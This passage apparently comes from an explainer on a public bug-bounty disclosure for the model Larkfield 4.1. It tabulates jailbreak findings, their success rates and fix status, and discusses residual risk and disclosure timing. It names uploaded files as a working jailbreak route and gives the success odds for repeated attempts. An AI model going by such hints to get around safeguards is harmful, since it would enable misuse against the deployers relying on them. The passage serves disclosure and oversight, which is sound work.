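| C | High | Jailbreak on five questions, using uploaded files | 9 July | 9 of 20 runs | Partly fixed; 3 of 100 runs, by the finder |
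| D | Medium; the finder says high | Jailbreak on two questions | 15 July | 16 of 20 runs | Fixed 21 August; 0 of 100 runs, by Larkfield |
| E | Medium | Withheld | 20 July | Withheld | Open; extension ends 17 December |
| F | Low | Partial answer to one question | 31 July | 2 of 20 runs | Fixed 2 September; 0 of 100 runs, by Larkfield |

A hospital that uses Larkfield 4.1 can see that the company has fixed the worst flaw and that two others still need work. It can ask Larkfield about finding E without knowing how the attack works. The finder of D can also explain publicly why she thinks the company underrated it.

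Finding C is the riskiest entry. Its jailbreak works in only 3 per cent of runs, but someone who made 50 independent attempts would have about a 78 per cent chance of at least one success. Attackers can also learn from the notice that uploaded files are worth trying. Perhaps Larkfield should have asked for an extension, as it did for E. An extension would have delayed these details until 6 December at the latest, while the number of findings and their severity stayed public.

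The totals also help readers interpret the next round. One tester in 40 found a universal jailbreak. If 40 new testers each had the same 1 in 40 chance, there would be about a 36 per cent chance that none of them would find one, even if Larkfield had not improved its safeguards. Finding none next year would therefore be only weak evidence that the safeguards had become stronger.
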